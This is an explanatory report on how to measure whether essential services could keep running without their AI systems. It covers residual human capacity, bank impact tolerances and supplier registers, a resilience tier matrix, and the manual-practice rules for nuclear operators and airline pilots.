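# Measuring a society's ability to operate without its AI systems

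## What it means to operate without AI

A society's ability to operate without its AI systems is its ability to keep essential services running at a tolerable level after losing the AI they normally use. That loss can result from an outage, a supplier's decision, a cyberattack or a government order. People must then do the work with their own skills and simpler tools. Regulators asked similar questions about other systems before modern AI. Aviation regulators ask whether pilots can still fly an aircraft by hand, and bank supervisors ask how long payments can stop before customers come to serious harm. Such questions are harder to answer for AI because organisations use it for many kinds of work at once, and the people who used to do that work move on or fall out of practice.

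### Stopping and carrying on

Operators in an electricity control room keep supply equal to demand from minute to minute and approve the switching that isolates a power line before a crew works on it. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from ERCOT, which manages about 90% of the Texas electric load, describes machine-learning tools already in use in the control room. One forecasts the charge held in batteries and the demand of large flexible users, and another flags unusual market prices. The paper also discusses future software that would give operators real-time recommendations.

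Suppose the operators of a control room come to distrust their AI system's recommendations. They can stop using the system if they have a working control that turns it off and the authority to use it. They then have to carry on without it, producing the next forecast within minutes and sending repair crews the instructions they are waiting for. Unlike the ability to stop, the ability to carry on depends on having enough people on shift, skills in recent use, and information that reaches the room by some route other than the AI.

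*The Best AI System Is Not the One That Never Fails*, a Mail & Guardian opinion article on control rooms, calls the first ability human override and the second operational fallback. A room can have one without the other. If the operators no longer practise the task and the written procedures assume automated analysis is always available, switching off the AI only removes something they depend on.

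Many organisations have a written plan for a manual fallback, which would continue the service with human work or simple non-AI tools, but the plan alone does not show that they could carry it out. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a framework for firms, treats such a fallback as fictional if the organisation has dismantled the old manual process or let it decay. By that standard, human oversight protects a service only if the manual process has staff who can still work without the AI and who practise it often enough to keep it usable.

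### Which AI, for how long, and what must continue

A society's ability to operate without AI can be tested only once someone has specified which AI systems are unavailable, for how long, and how much of the service must continue.

The narrowest loss is that of a single supplier. Anthropic withdrew its two most capable models on 12 June 2026 after a US government order, as *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts. The company restored them worldwide by 1 July, and other companies' models stayed available throughout. A loss of this kind mostly tests substitutability, which is how readily an organisation can replace the missing part with another supplier, a simpler tool or people. If a rival's model takes over within the hour, the loss doesn't show how well staff can work without AI.

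A wider loss would cover all frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems from every supplier. The widest would cover all machine learning, including older predictive software that engineers installed long before chatbots and may no longer think of as AI. These two losses would have quite different effects in a control room. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with Australian and other partners, sorts industrial AI by layer, from sensors and controllers at the bottom to business networks at the top. Predictive machine learning typically sits in the lower, operational layers and large language models in the business layers. Losing every language model would therefore disrupt planning and paperwork first, while losing all machine learning would also affect fault detection,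 maintenance forecasts and, in some plants, the small controllers that balance loads.

The widest version is also the hardest to specify, because an operator may not know everything it covers. Equipment makers now build AI into their devices, some of which need an internet connection to function. CISA advises operators to demand that vendors disclose any AI in their products and to keep an inventory of it. Even the widest version leaves computers in the control room, since fixed-logic control and conventional statistics can run without any machine learning. In the same guidance, CISA asks for failsafes that return a process to "traditional automation or manual" operation.

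Duration changes the problem as much as scope does. For a few hours, operators can reuse yesterday's forecast and postpone whatever can wait. Over several weeks, the postponed work comes due and the people on extended shifts tire. If the loss is permanent, as in a reversal (a lasting decision to withdraw AI from a function), people have to take the work over for good and train their own successors. *AI Debris* (2026), which looks at what failed AI systems leave behind, warns that organisations often expect human capability to return by itself once the system has gone. They may instead find a shortage of skilled staff, lost tacit knowledge and less confidence in human decisions.

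The minimum service level is the lowest output and quality at which a service still meets essential needs. Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities be legally required to sustain a defined minimum during an AI interruption, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or keep water flowing. He would leave the exact level to rules for each sector, and he finds no such duty in existing continuity law or in the AI instruments he surveyed. The minimum can be far below normal output, particularly where AI has led a service to do more than it used to. It can also rise as an interruption goes on, because maintenance can be postponed for a month but not for two years.

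### Residual human capacity and restoration time

With those choices made, the ability to carry on can have a number. Residual human capacity is what people can still deliver, at a stated quality and volume, when the AI they normally use is gone. For a single function:

**residual human capacity = unaided output ÷ minimum service level**

Unaided output is the volume of work that staff can sustain without the AI in question while keeping quality at or above a fixed floor. The measure is the ratio of this output to the minimum required to meet essential needs, so 1 means staff can just meet those needs and 0.5 means they can meet half of them. The ratio uses the minimum rather than normal output because the aim is to find out whether the essential part of the service survives. A team that manages only a third of its usual volume may still be able to provide that part.

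The ratio describes what people can do without AI, not how much they use it. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) makes this distinction formally, with separate variables for a person's capability, their pattern of dependence on AI, and the work they actually hand over. Usage statistics record only the last of these, so two teams that each hand nine in ten tasks to an AI would look the same even if only one could do all ten without it.

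In a hypothetical power-grid control room, a language model normally drafts 200 switching plans a day, each a list of steps that makes a line safe to work on, and engineers check the drafts. Separate machine-learning software forecasts demand. If these AI systems are lost temporarily, the control room must still produce at least 80 plans a day, enough for urgent repairs, and at most 2% of plans may contain a dangerous error. If the loss is permanent, the minimum rises to 120, because routine maintenance cannot be postponed indefinitely.

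The managers switch off the language model for a trial, and the engineers write 90 plans a day. Ninety divided by 80 is about 1.13, which would pass if there were no quality floor, but 6% of the plans contain a dangerous error. When the engineers slow down until the error rate falls to 2%, they finish 60 plans a day. Residual human capacity is therefore 60 ÷ 80, or 0.75, and the room fails the trial.

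The same room gets different results under different versions of "without AI". All the figures are invented.

| AI removed | Duration | Plans per day at the quality floor | Minimum per day | Residual human capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All language models | 3 days, with extended shifts | 84 | 80 | 1.05 |
| All language models | 6 weeks | 60 | 80 | 0.75 |
| All language models | Permanent | 60 | 120 | 0.50 |
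| All machine learning, including demand forecasts | 3 days, with extended shifts | 48 | 80 | 0.60 |

A manager who had tested only the first case could truthfully report that the control room can operate without AI. The engineers are the same in all four rows, so a figure for residual human capacity means little unless the scope, duration and minimum are stated with it.

A quality floor based only on average accuracy can miss differences in which failures people are able to catch. An appendix to *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* describes two learning histories that leave people with the same 68% accuracy when they work unaided, but able to catch different AI failures. For switching plans, the floor would have to name the errors that kill people, as well as cap the overall error rate.

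Restoration time, the companion measure, is how long it takes to bring a service back to its minimum service level without AI. Suppose the invented room can recall engineers who moved to other departments, and a nine-week refresher course raises output from 60 plans a day to 80. Its restoration time is then nine weeks. In a six-week outage, the AI would return before the engineers finished the course, leaving a backlog of 840 essential plans. A second control room that also scored 0.75 but had no former engineers to recall would be far worse off, because it would need eighteen months to recruit and train new ones.

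Even a room that scores above 1 has some restoration time, since staff must come in and find the old procedures. In a room that scores below 1, most of that time is spent waiting for training to take effect. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) illustrates this with a simple model in which training that starts after a disruption cannot improve any decision due before the training takes effect.

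### Why measure it

Measuring this ability matters mainly because people who cannot carry on without an AI system are not fully free to stop it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes an organisation that keeps its legal authority and its physical access to the off switch but finds it harder and harder to intervene, because it has no workable alternative. The paper's test is whether people can reverse a delegation in practice. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) applies a similar test to refusal, under which an opt-out is not meaningful if it brings delay, worse service or practical exclusion. By that test, a grid operator has no meaningful opt-out if its only alternative to a suspect AI system is a week of blackouts.

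Even if an AI system obeys every instruction, including an instruction to shut down, a society may depend on it so heavily that nobody can give that instruction without causing unacceptable harm.

A society can lose the ability to operate without AI even if nobody acts foolishly. In the two-period model of a firm in *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), the worker produces less than a functioning AI does, so keeping the worker engaged in the task lowers output today. A manager who gives the task to the AI gains at once, and any loss comes later. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models a similar process across a population. People delegate more when the AI is more capable than they are and when others around them delegate, and their own capability decays in proportion to how much they delegate. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes a loss that takes longer to show. The routine tasks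 that go to AI first are also the ones on which junior staff learn, so an office can keep its experts for years while it stops producing new ones.

Better AI may make this worse. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models a worker who gains skill by working through cases on which the AI fails and loses skill on cases left to the machine. The share of cases that people must work themselves to hold their skill steady comes out as

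h = γ ÷ (φπ + γ)

where π is the AI's failure rate, φ the rate of learning and γ the rate of forgetting. If learning and forgetting run at equal rates, an AI that fails once in ten cases requires people to work about 91% of cases themselves, and one that fails once in a hundred requires about 99%. The result leans heavily on its assumption about learning. If people also learn by checking correct outputs, the required share falls. These are all models, and they show that sensible choices can add up to a loss of capacity without showing how fast any real control room is losing it. Finding that out takes measurement.

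There is a serious case against worrying about the loss of skills to AI. Societies have dropped many skills without regret. Telephone companies no longer keep operators who can connect every call by hand, few engineers can use a slide rule, and no government keeps either skill in reserve. Practice takes time that people could spend on something more useful, and *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* acknowledges that delegation can be worthwhile because it frees people to acquire more valuable expertise. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) rejects maximal human independence as a goal. It suggests that people can delegate some functions with little consequence, but that others must stay within human reach because people still have to supervise them, contest their results or recover them after a failure.

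This objection seems correct but incomplete. A low score is not a harm in itself, and lost capacity matters only where people might want to return to working without the technology, or might face an outage longer than the service can withstand. Nobody expects to have to withdraw the pocket calculator, which is cheap, comes from many makers and takes no actions of its own. Frontier AI, however, comes from a handful of companies. A government order has already cut off every user's access to two leading models at short notice, and a dangerous fault discovered late could give people reason to withdraw a model from many services at once. Measurement does not settle whether a working fallback is worth paying for in a given function, but a government that never measures will not know which functions it could still run without AI, and may find out only when it wants to stop using a system.

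## How bank rules map dependence and limit disruption

Banks in the UK and the EU already have to find out which of their services would stop if they lost a system or a supplier, and how soon that would harm someone. Regulators wrote these duties for technology in general, so they also cover AI. The duties include a method for tracing what a service depends on, which a government could also apply to hospitals or power grids. But the method can miss dependence on AI itself, because a bank can pass by switching from one AI supplier to another even if nobody on its staff can still do the work.

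### From a service to a tested limit

A bank first identifies a service that outsiders rely on, such as sending a payment or withdrawing cash. It maps the people, systems and suppliers behind that service and sets a limit on disruption based on how much users could bear. It then tests whether it would stay within that limit in a severe but plausible scenario, and fixes any weaknesses it finds.

A hypothetical bank sends payments for its customers, and a filter holds 9,000 unusual ones a day for review. A language model from an outside supplier reads the details of each held payment and recommends releasing or blocking it. Six analysts approve the recommendations in batches. Before the bank bought the model, 150 analysts each reviewed 60 payments a day by hand.

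The bank's map lists the filter, the language model, the payment platform, the official lists of sanctioned people and the six analysts. The managers also trace each supplier's own suppliers and find that the model runs in the same cloud data centre as the payment platform, so one failure there could stop both. When setting the limit, they find that 3,000 of the held payments are urgent because they pay wages or complete house purchases. Customers would be seriously harmed if these payments stopped for more than 24 hours.

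For the test, the managers assume that the model's supplier is down for three days. The six analysts can clear only 360 payments a day, so the bank fails the test badly. A contract with a second model supplier costs less than hiring more analysts, so the bank signs one, and its engineers write software to move the work to that supplier. In a repeat test, the switch takes four hours and the bank stays within its limit.

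ISO 22301, the international standard for business continuity, applies the same reasoning to organisations of any kind. Continuity planners who follow it work with three quantities:

| Quantity | Meaning | In the invented bank |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum tolerable period of disruption | The time after which the effects of not resuming an activity become unacceptable | 24 hours |
| Recovery time objective | The target time for resuming the activity at a minimum acceptable capacity, which must fall within the tolerable period | 8 hours |
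| Minimum business continuity objective | The lowest level of service that is acceptable during the disruption | 3,000 payments a day |

The last of these is close to the minimum service level, the divisor in residual human capacity. The recovery time objective resembles restoration time, but it is a target rather than a finding, so a bank can write eight hours into its plan whether or not it could recover that quickly.

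The standard also lets the organisation choose how it recovers. The invented bank can restore its minimum service in four hours by switching to the second supplier. Without any AI, it would need 50 analysts to clear 3,000 payments a day, 44 more than it has. If hiring and training them took six months, so would restoring the service. The continuity plan has to include only the four-hour figure.

### The UK and EU rules

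UK regulators express the limit as an impact tolerance. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets, defines an impact tolerance in its Handbook as the maximum tolerable level of disruption to an important business service. Beyond that level, further disruption could cause intolerable harm to clients or endanger the UK financial system. A firm must state its tolerance as a length of time and can add other measures, such as the number of customers affected. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, has similar rules. Since the end of March 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within their tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios.

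Under ISO 22301, an organisation decides what disruption is unacceptable to itself, so a bank that would lose little money from a two-day stoppage might accept one. The UK rules instead base impact tolerances on harm to customers and the financial system. A measure of a society's ability to operate without AI also needs to count harm to others, because a hospital or grid operator may bear only a small part of the harm its failure causes.

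FCA rules also require the firm to document the people, processes, technology, facilities and information necessary to deliver each important service. The resulting map covers human capacity only in part, because it includes only the people the service needs as it runs now. When the invented bank installed its language model, 144 analysts were no longer necessary, so the map no longer included them. It now shows six analysts and a model, with no record that the work once took 150 people.

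The choice of scenarios can hide the same loss. FCA guidance suggests that firms consider losing key people, a supplier's service and the underlying technology. A bank that tests these one at a time may pass every test, because a model can cover for missing people and a second model can replace the first. Operating without AI is harder than either test, because the technology fails after the people have already gone.

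The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 and goes into more detail about suppliers. Every financial firm under the act keeps a register of its contracts for information and communication technology. *The AI Resilience Gap* points out that this includes AI when it supports a financial service. Before signing a contract that supports a critical or important function, the firm has to consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace. The European Commission's templates for the register have a field for substitutability, with four ratings from "not substitutable" to "easily substitutable", and another for any alternative suppliers the firm has identified.

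DORA also requires firms to have exit plans for these contracts. An exit plan sets out how the firm would move the work to another supplier or in-house without interrupting its services. Firms must test these plans sufficiently and review them periodically, and they must test their continuity plans at least once a year. Firms that supervisors select must also let testers attack their live systems at least every three years, which tests their defences but not their ability to work without those systems.

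The register's field for bringing a service back in-house comes closest to recording human capacity. But a bank could rate this as easy because it plans to run an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, on its own servers. The register of contracts also leaves out AI the bank built itself, although analysts can fall out of practice as quickly with that as with a bought model. AI built in-house belongs in a separate inventory of the firm's technology.

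### Suppliers that many banks share

A supplier's failure can hit many banks at once, and no bank can tell from its own map how widely that dependence is shared. The UK and the EU therefore each have a regime for critical third parties, the suppliers whose failure could disrupt the financial system.

In the UK, the Treasury decides which suppliers to designate as critical third parties, and the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA oversee them jointly. Oversight of the first four, the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, began on 13 July 2026 (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). These five supply investment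 technology, market data and payment services.

None of the nine is a standalone AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop AI models and sell access to them, but the UK government's announcement, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, describes them as cloud providers and does not mention AI. The law sets no maximum, so the Treasury can add more names, but it expects the total to stay small.

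The EU published its first list of critical providers, naming 19, in November 2025. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) says the three European supervisory authorities drew on the registers that firms keep under DORA. They assessed systemic relevance, concentration and how easily firms could replace each provider. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) says the list consists of large cloud companies, data centres, network operators and suppliers of specialised financial technology. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on it.

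Designating an AI developer would let regulators see its weaknesses and demand repairs, which would probably make outages rarer. It would not help a bank's staff work through an outage, because oversight covers only the resilience of what the supplier provides. The FCA stresses that each bank remains responsible for its own contingency planning. Rarer outages could even give staff fewer chances to practise working without AI.

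Banks' reliance on outside AI has grown quickly, judging by a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published in October 2026. Third-party systems made up 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material to their business, up from 35% in 2024 (Wraight, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, 2026). While 77% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the AI they had developed internally, 24% did so for AI from suppliers. For highly material third-party systems, 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and on contract terms (Legal 500, *AI In Financial Services*, 2026).

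Firms also rely on a small number of suppliers. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), the three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the relationships that firms reported in that category, and the three largest sellers of access to AI models accounted for 54% in theirs. Firms classed many of their cloud relationships as highly critical and hard to replace, yet only a minority had tested their exit plans.

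These figures need some caution. Legal 500 explains that most of the detailed findings come from the 105 of 196 responding firms that completed the full survey, and that both the mix of firms and the questions had changed since 2024. The survey describes only the firms that took part, but it still gives a useful picture of supplier dependence. An untested exit plan is weak evidence that a bank could change supplier, and even a tested one may show only that the bank could move to another AI.

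### What UK authorities have said and tested

UK authorities have discussed dependence on AI mainly as a problem of concentration. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that reliance on a few suppliers of models and infrastructure could create risks to the whole financial system. The House of Commons Treasury Committee heard evidence that UK firms rely too heavily on a small number of providers. In a January 2026 report, it accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach and called for AI-specific stress tests.

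Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected that description in an April 2026 letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. The committee was still dissatisfied and criticised the Treasury for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies under the critical third parties regime by the end of the year, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). By late November the regime covered the large cloud companies but not the specialist AI developers.

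In a joint statement in May 2026, the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury addressed a different danger, attackers using AI. According to *The AI Resilience Gap*, they warned that frontier models already exceed skilled human practitioners in cyber capability. They told firms to improve their handling of security weaknesses, oversight of suppliers and ability to recover, but introduced no new rules.

The Bank has announced testing of AI risks, but it has not announced a test of losing AI. Breeden said in April 2026 that the work would focus on herding, in which many AI systems react to market stress in the same way and deepen a sell-off by selling together. Such a test examines the harm AI can do while it is running. A test of losing AI would have to remove it and measure what the remaining staff can do.

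The FCA has left such preparation to individual firms. In October 2026 Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, said firms must stress-test their AI systems and plan for failure. The regulator also confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. Those reports could in time show how firms coped when an AI system failed, if they record who took over the work and how much those people completed.

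### Shelby's matrix

Jonathan Shelby, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, tries to bring AI fully into this method in *The AI Resilience Gap*. He argues that most AI governance is about whether a system is safe, fair and accurate, while resilience rules are about whether a service survives the system's failure. A bank can own a well-documented, accurate model and still have no way to continue without it. Different departments often handle these two questions and keep separate registers, so a model can pass its fairness review without anyone linking it to the service that would stop if it failed.

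Shelby's framework begins with a register of every AI component behind each important service, including those that arrive inside a purchased product. The firm then judges each component by its criticality, meaning how much damage its loss would do to the service, and by its substitutability. For the latter he uses three classes:

- A dependency is *substitutable* if the firm could adopt another model or supplier with acceptable effort and within an acceptable time.
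- It is *degradable* if the service could fall back, within its impact tolerance, on a reduced or non-AI path such as a manual process or a fixed set of rules.
- It is *irreducible* if no workable fallback exists, so that losing the AI means losing the service.

Combining these classes with high or low criticality gives four tiers, each with its own treatment:

| Tier | Dependency | What the firm should do |
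|---|---|---|
| 1 | High criticality, irreducible | Inform the board, seek assurance from the supplier, plan an exit and work to create a substitute |
| 2 | High criticality, degradable or substitutable | Set a tolerance for running with the AI degraded or removed, and rehearse the fallback |
| 3 | Low criticality, irreducible | Contain it, and watch that critical services do not come to rely on it |
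| 4 | Low criticality, substitutable | Apply ordinary monitoring and change control |

Shelby does not count a documented but unstaffed fallback as a control, so a critical dependency with only that kind of fallback stays in Tier 1, however it is listed in the register. The tier therefore depends on a firm's staff as well as its technology, and a firm could move from Tier 2 to Tier 1 without changing its software.

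His customer-service example shows how that could happen. A firm uses a language-model assistant to answer first-line queries and keeps a staffed contact centre that could handle all of them. The assistant is critical but degradable, so it belongs in Tier 2. Managers may then see a quiet contact centre and reduce its staff. Each cut looks sensible while the assistant works, but eventually the centre has too few staff to take over.

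In another of Shelby's examples, a firm replaces its fixed rules for spotting suspicious transactions with a machine-learning model. If it has scrapped the rules and has no other non-AI path, the model falls into Tier 1. Shelby suggests that the firm might keep a maintained set of rules as a fallback. The rules need upkeep because fraudsters change their methods, and rules left unrevised for three years would miss much of the current fraud. A rules engine reduces the number of people needed in an outage, but the firm still needs staff who understand fraud well enough to write new rules.

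Shelby would also have the firm assess each supplier across all the services that rely on it. One supplier's model might power the customer-service assistant, several internal tools and the software that reads new customers' documents. Each use may seem minor, but all of them would stop together if the model became unavailable.

Shelby applies this proposal to three stylised examples and reports no trial in a real firm, so nobody yet knows whether two assessors would put the same system in the same tier. He acknowledges that the ratings are qualitative and suggests a numerical score for the time and effort a substitution would take. Restoration time without AI could be part of that score.

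### Failure without an outage

An impact tolerance measured in hours is counted from when a service stops, but an AI system can fail while it continues to run. Shelby calls this silent degradation. A model's accuracy can fall because the cases it processes differ from its training data, or because the supplier has changed the underlying model. The model still produces output on time and in the right format, so software that checks only for outages detects no problem. In his example, a lender starts lending to a new group of customers, and its credit model still scores every application promptly, but the scores become less and less accurate for the new applicants.

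The invented bank shows why this kind of failure can demand more human capacity than an outage does. Suppose the supplier updates the language model, and the share of wrong recommendations rises from 2% to 6%. The analysts approve recommendations in batches and do not notice for 30 days. In that time the model handles 270,000 held payments and makes about 10,800 more errors than it would have without the update. The service never stops, so the failure does not breach a tolerance based on duration.

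When the managers discover the fault, they do not know which decisions were wrong. Rechecking all 270,000 decisions by hand would take the six analysts 750 days, with no time left for new cases. Checking a well-chosen sample and the riskiest payments first would greatly shorten the work, but the bank would still need skilled people for both the backlog and each day's payments.

Shelby proposes extending the impact tolerance to correctness. The firm decides in advance how inaccurate a model may become before it counts as failed, much as residual human capacity has a quality floor. It monitors incoming cases for changes and regularly tests the model on cases with known answers. When accuracy falls below the threshold, the firm switches to its fallback. He concedes that this is much harder when the model belongs to an outside supplier who can change it without notice. Many banks in the 2026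 survey are in this position.

The bank also needs staff who can judge cases without the model, both to detect its errors and to run the fallback. Customer complaints will eventually expose some fraudulent payments that the model released, but payments it wrongly blocked may leave less trace. If the team has shrunk and its skills have declined, the bank may start its fallback late and then carry it out badly.

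### What a pass leaves out

With its second supplier in place, the invented bank recovers in four hours, within its 24-hour limit. Its residual human capacity is 360 ÷ 3,000, or 0.12. Shelby's matrix would place both this bank and one with a fully staffed manual process in Tier 2, which includes dependencies that are either substitutable or degradable.

It makes sense for a bank regulator to group a second AI with a manual team as backups. The regulator wants to keep payments moving, and losing one supplier is more likely than losing all of them. If one supplier fails, a second AI restores the full volume within hours, while even a good manual team might manage only the urgent cases. Requiring every bank to keep 150 analysts would be expensive and might give customers worse service during an ordinary outage.

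The second supplier does not help, however, if the bank wants to remove AI from the work, or if one fault or government order affects both models. The two suppliers may also have more in common than is clear from their contracts, because one company's product can run on another company's model. A bank that chose its own scenarios before June 2026 might well have dismissed as implausible a government order that led to the worldwide withdrawal of two leading models. Impact tolerances also usually cover short disruptions, so a fallback that is adequate for 24 hours may be useless in a reversal.

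A few extra fields in the register would distinguish replacing an AI supplier from working without AI. The right-hand column gives the invented bank's entries.

| Extra field | What the firm would record | Entry for held payments |
|---|---|---|
| Non-AI path | How people would do the work with simple tools | Analysts check each payment against the customer's history and the sanctions lists |
| Output on that path | Volume at the quality floor, against the minimum service level | 360 a day, against 3,000 |
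| Named staff | Who would do the work, and which other fallbacks count on the same people | Six analysts, four of whom are also in the fraud helpline's plan |
| Date last exercised | When staff last used the path, and which AI systems were off | Never; the bank has tested only the switch to the second supplier |
| Restoration time without AI | How long the firm would need to reach the minimum with people | Six months, to hire and train 44 analysts |

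The names matter because separate plans can rely on the same people. If the fraud helpline lost its AI at the same time and called on the four analysts in its plan, only two would remain for held payments. They could clear 120 a day, which lowers residual human capacity from 0.12 to 0.04. Neither plan would look wrong on its own. Firms could also double count by each expecting to hire from the same small pool of former specialists, so adding up their registers could overstate national capacity.

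Firms would fill in these fields themselves, and they have reasons to overstate how well they could work without AI. A manager could list six people who last did the work unaided years ago. The date of the last exercise is a partial check, because supervisors can ask for that day's records, including how many cases staff completed and how many they got wrong. If the entry is "never", supervisors know that the output figure beside it is only an estimate.

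The cost would depend mostly on how many systems the requirement covered. In the 2026 survey, firms rated around 7% of their AI systems as highly material, according to Wraight. Regulators could begin with those, but they would have to check the ratings, because a firm could avoid the extra fields by rating a system as less important than it is.

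## Manual-operation drills and practice rules in critical services

Nuclear plants and airlines must track when each operator and pilot last did the job, which bank rules do not require. US regulators also require operators and pilots to practise at fixed intervals, and reactor operators take a test every year. Regulators designed these rules for control panels and cockpits, but similar ones could apply to staff who work with AI. The main difficulty, as a federal audit of airline training shows, is that a regulator can require practice for decades without learning whether people can still do the work by hand.

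### Reactor operators

The people who run a US nuclear reactor hold personal licences from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), each valid only at the plant named on it. To stay active, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Licenses* requires operators to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the job every calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must work 40 hours under a licensed colleague before resuming, including a complete tour of the plant and the procedures for handing over a shift.

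The minimum is 56 or 60 hours a quarter, a little over a tenth of a full-time job. An operator can complete these ordinary shifts while the plant runs steadily and all its automatic controls work. The shifts keep the operator familiar with the plant and its current condition, but provide little evidence of how he or she would cope with a failure.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires every reactor operator to go through a retraining programme, in cycles of no more than two years, and to pass a written examination and an annual operating test. The operating test covers a sample of the skills that the Code of Federal Regulations lists for new operators, such as recognising alarms and working the controls in normal, abnormal and emergency situations.

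The standard retraining programme also lists 27 manoeuvres and faults, which apply where they fit the plant's design. Operators practise twelve of them every year, including a plant shutdown, a loss of coolant and a large power change with the control rods in manual. They practise the other fifteen every two years. One of these is a malfunction of an automatic control system that affects the nuclear reaction, which is close to what a service that depends on AI would need to rehearse. Operators can practise on a simulator if it behaves like their plant and has a similar arrangement of instruments and controls.

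Some of this practice does not require people to use the controls themselves. Senior operators get credit for directing a manoeuvre that somebody else carries out, and staff who rehearse an emergency at the real control panel need only discuss what they would do. The NRC can also approve a programme that a plant has designed from its own analysis of the job, in place of the standard list.

A US nuclear plant keeps each operator's examination papers, answers and test results until the operator's licence is due for renewal, so an inspector can check performance as well as attendance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can also set the examination and run the operating test itself instead of relying on the plant's results. If an operator fails, the Commission can require more training before the operator returns to work.

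These rules may change. The NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026), a February slide presentation, lists them among the regulations under revision, with a proposal then expected in April. The text in force in August still contained the shift minimum, the 40 supervised hours and the annual test.

### Airline pilots

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification* rule requires airline pilots to have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the past 90 days, either in the type of aircraft they will fly or in an approved simulator.

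A pilot who lets the 90 days lapse must make three more takeoffs and landings, supervised by a check pilot, who assesses other pilots. One takeoff must include a simulated failure of the most critical engine, and one landing must follow an instrument approach at the lowest limits the airline may use. The check pilot can ask for extra manoeuvres before certifying that the pilot is proficient. Pilots who stay within the 90 days face no such assessment under this rule, although separate rules require regular training and checks for everyone.

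The rule sets no minimum amount of hand flying. Pilots normally fly part of the takeoff by hand, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) restricts autopilot use below 500 feet during takeoff and climb. After that, automation can control the aircraft for most of the flight. The equivalent rule for smaller commercial operators, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualifications*, counts only takeoffs and landings that a captain makes as "sole manipulator of the flight controls". A logbook entry that meets this requirement would show which pilot flew the aircraft, but not how long the autopilot was off.

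In the hypothetical power-grid control room, a similar rule might require each engineer to complete three switching plans every 90 days. An engineer could comply by approving three plans drafted by the language model, so the rule would be useful only if it required engineers to write the plans with the model switched off.

It would also have to set a sensible amount of practice. If the room had 20 engineers and each had to meet the reactor operators' minimum of 56 hours a quarter, they would work unaided for a total of 1,120 hours a quarter, about the working time of two full-time staff. Less working time would actually be lost, because the engineers would still produce plans during those hours, only more slowly.

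Rules for manual practice are easier to write for reactors and airliners than for most workplaces that use AI, because each has a fixed set of controls that a simulator can copy. A language model may do a different job for every person in an office, so a regulator would struggle to list tasks that everyone there should practise.

### What the aviation auditors found

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* cites a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying predicted manual performance better than total experience did. A regulator that relies on practice has to know how much of it takes place, but the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) reported that the FAA did not know how much pilots were practicing.

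The auditors visited nine airlines, chosen at random from 81. Senior FAA officials estimated that airline pilots use automation 90% of the time, but admitted that no industry-wide analysis supported the figure. Only two of the nine airlines had analysed data on how much their pilots used the autopilot. None of the initial simulator courses specified how long pilots should spend flying manually, and neither the FAA nor the airlines tracked which training exercises pilots flew by hand. The auditors concluded that the FAA had no way to determine how often pilots used their manual skills.

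In January 2013 the FAA issued a safety alert that asked airlines to promote manual flying in service and in training, but it never found out whether they did. Two of the nine airlines discouraged hand-flying under normal conditions. One told its pilots to use the highest level of automation and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments. Its managers told the auditors that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments, so the policy gave pilots little chance to practice even though it seemed consistent with the FAA's advice.

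Tests of ability had a similar weakness. Pilots had to show they could handle takeoffs, landings and abnormal events, but could use varying levels of automation to do so. A pilot who examined others for the FAA told the auditors that most candidates "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" to reduce the chance of a mistake. Such a test measures how well the pilot and the autopilot perform together, so a pilot could pass it for years while losing the ability to fly without the autopilot.

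Even the word "manual" is ambiguous. The auditors described four levels of automation. At the level they labelled "manual", the pilot steers by hand while an automatic throttle manages the engines and the flight computer displays guidance. The pilot flies without either only at the lowest level. Two airlines could therefore report the same number of manual hours and mean different things. So could two hospitals that each reported a day "without AI", if one had left its predictive software running.

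The auditors were also concerned about monitoring, which is how pilots notice that they need to take over. In July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214 crashed short of a runway at San Francisco. US investigators found that the crew did not properly understand the aircraft's automation, monitored their airspeed badly, let it fall too low, and failed to abandon the landing correctly. Yet only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans the auditors reviewed specifically mentioned monitoring. FAA inspectors said they did not know how to assess it, beyond listening for the announcements pilots make to each other.

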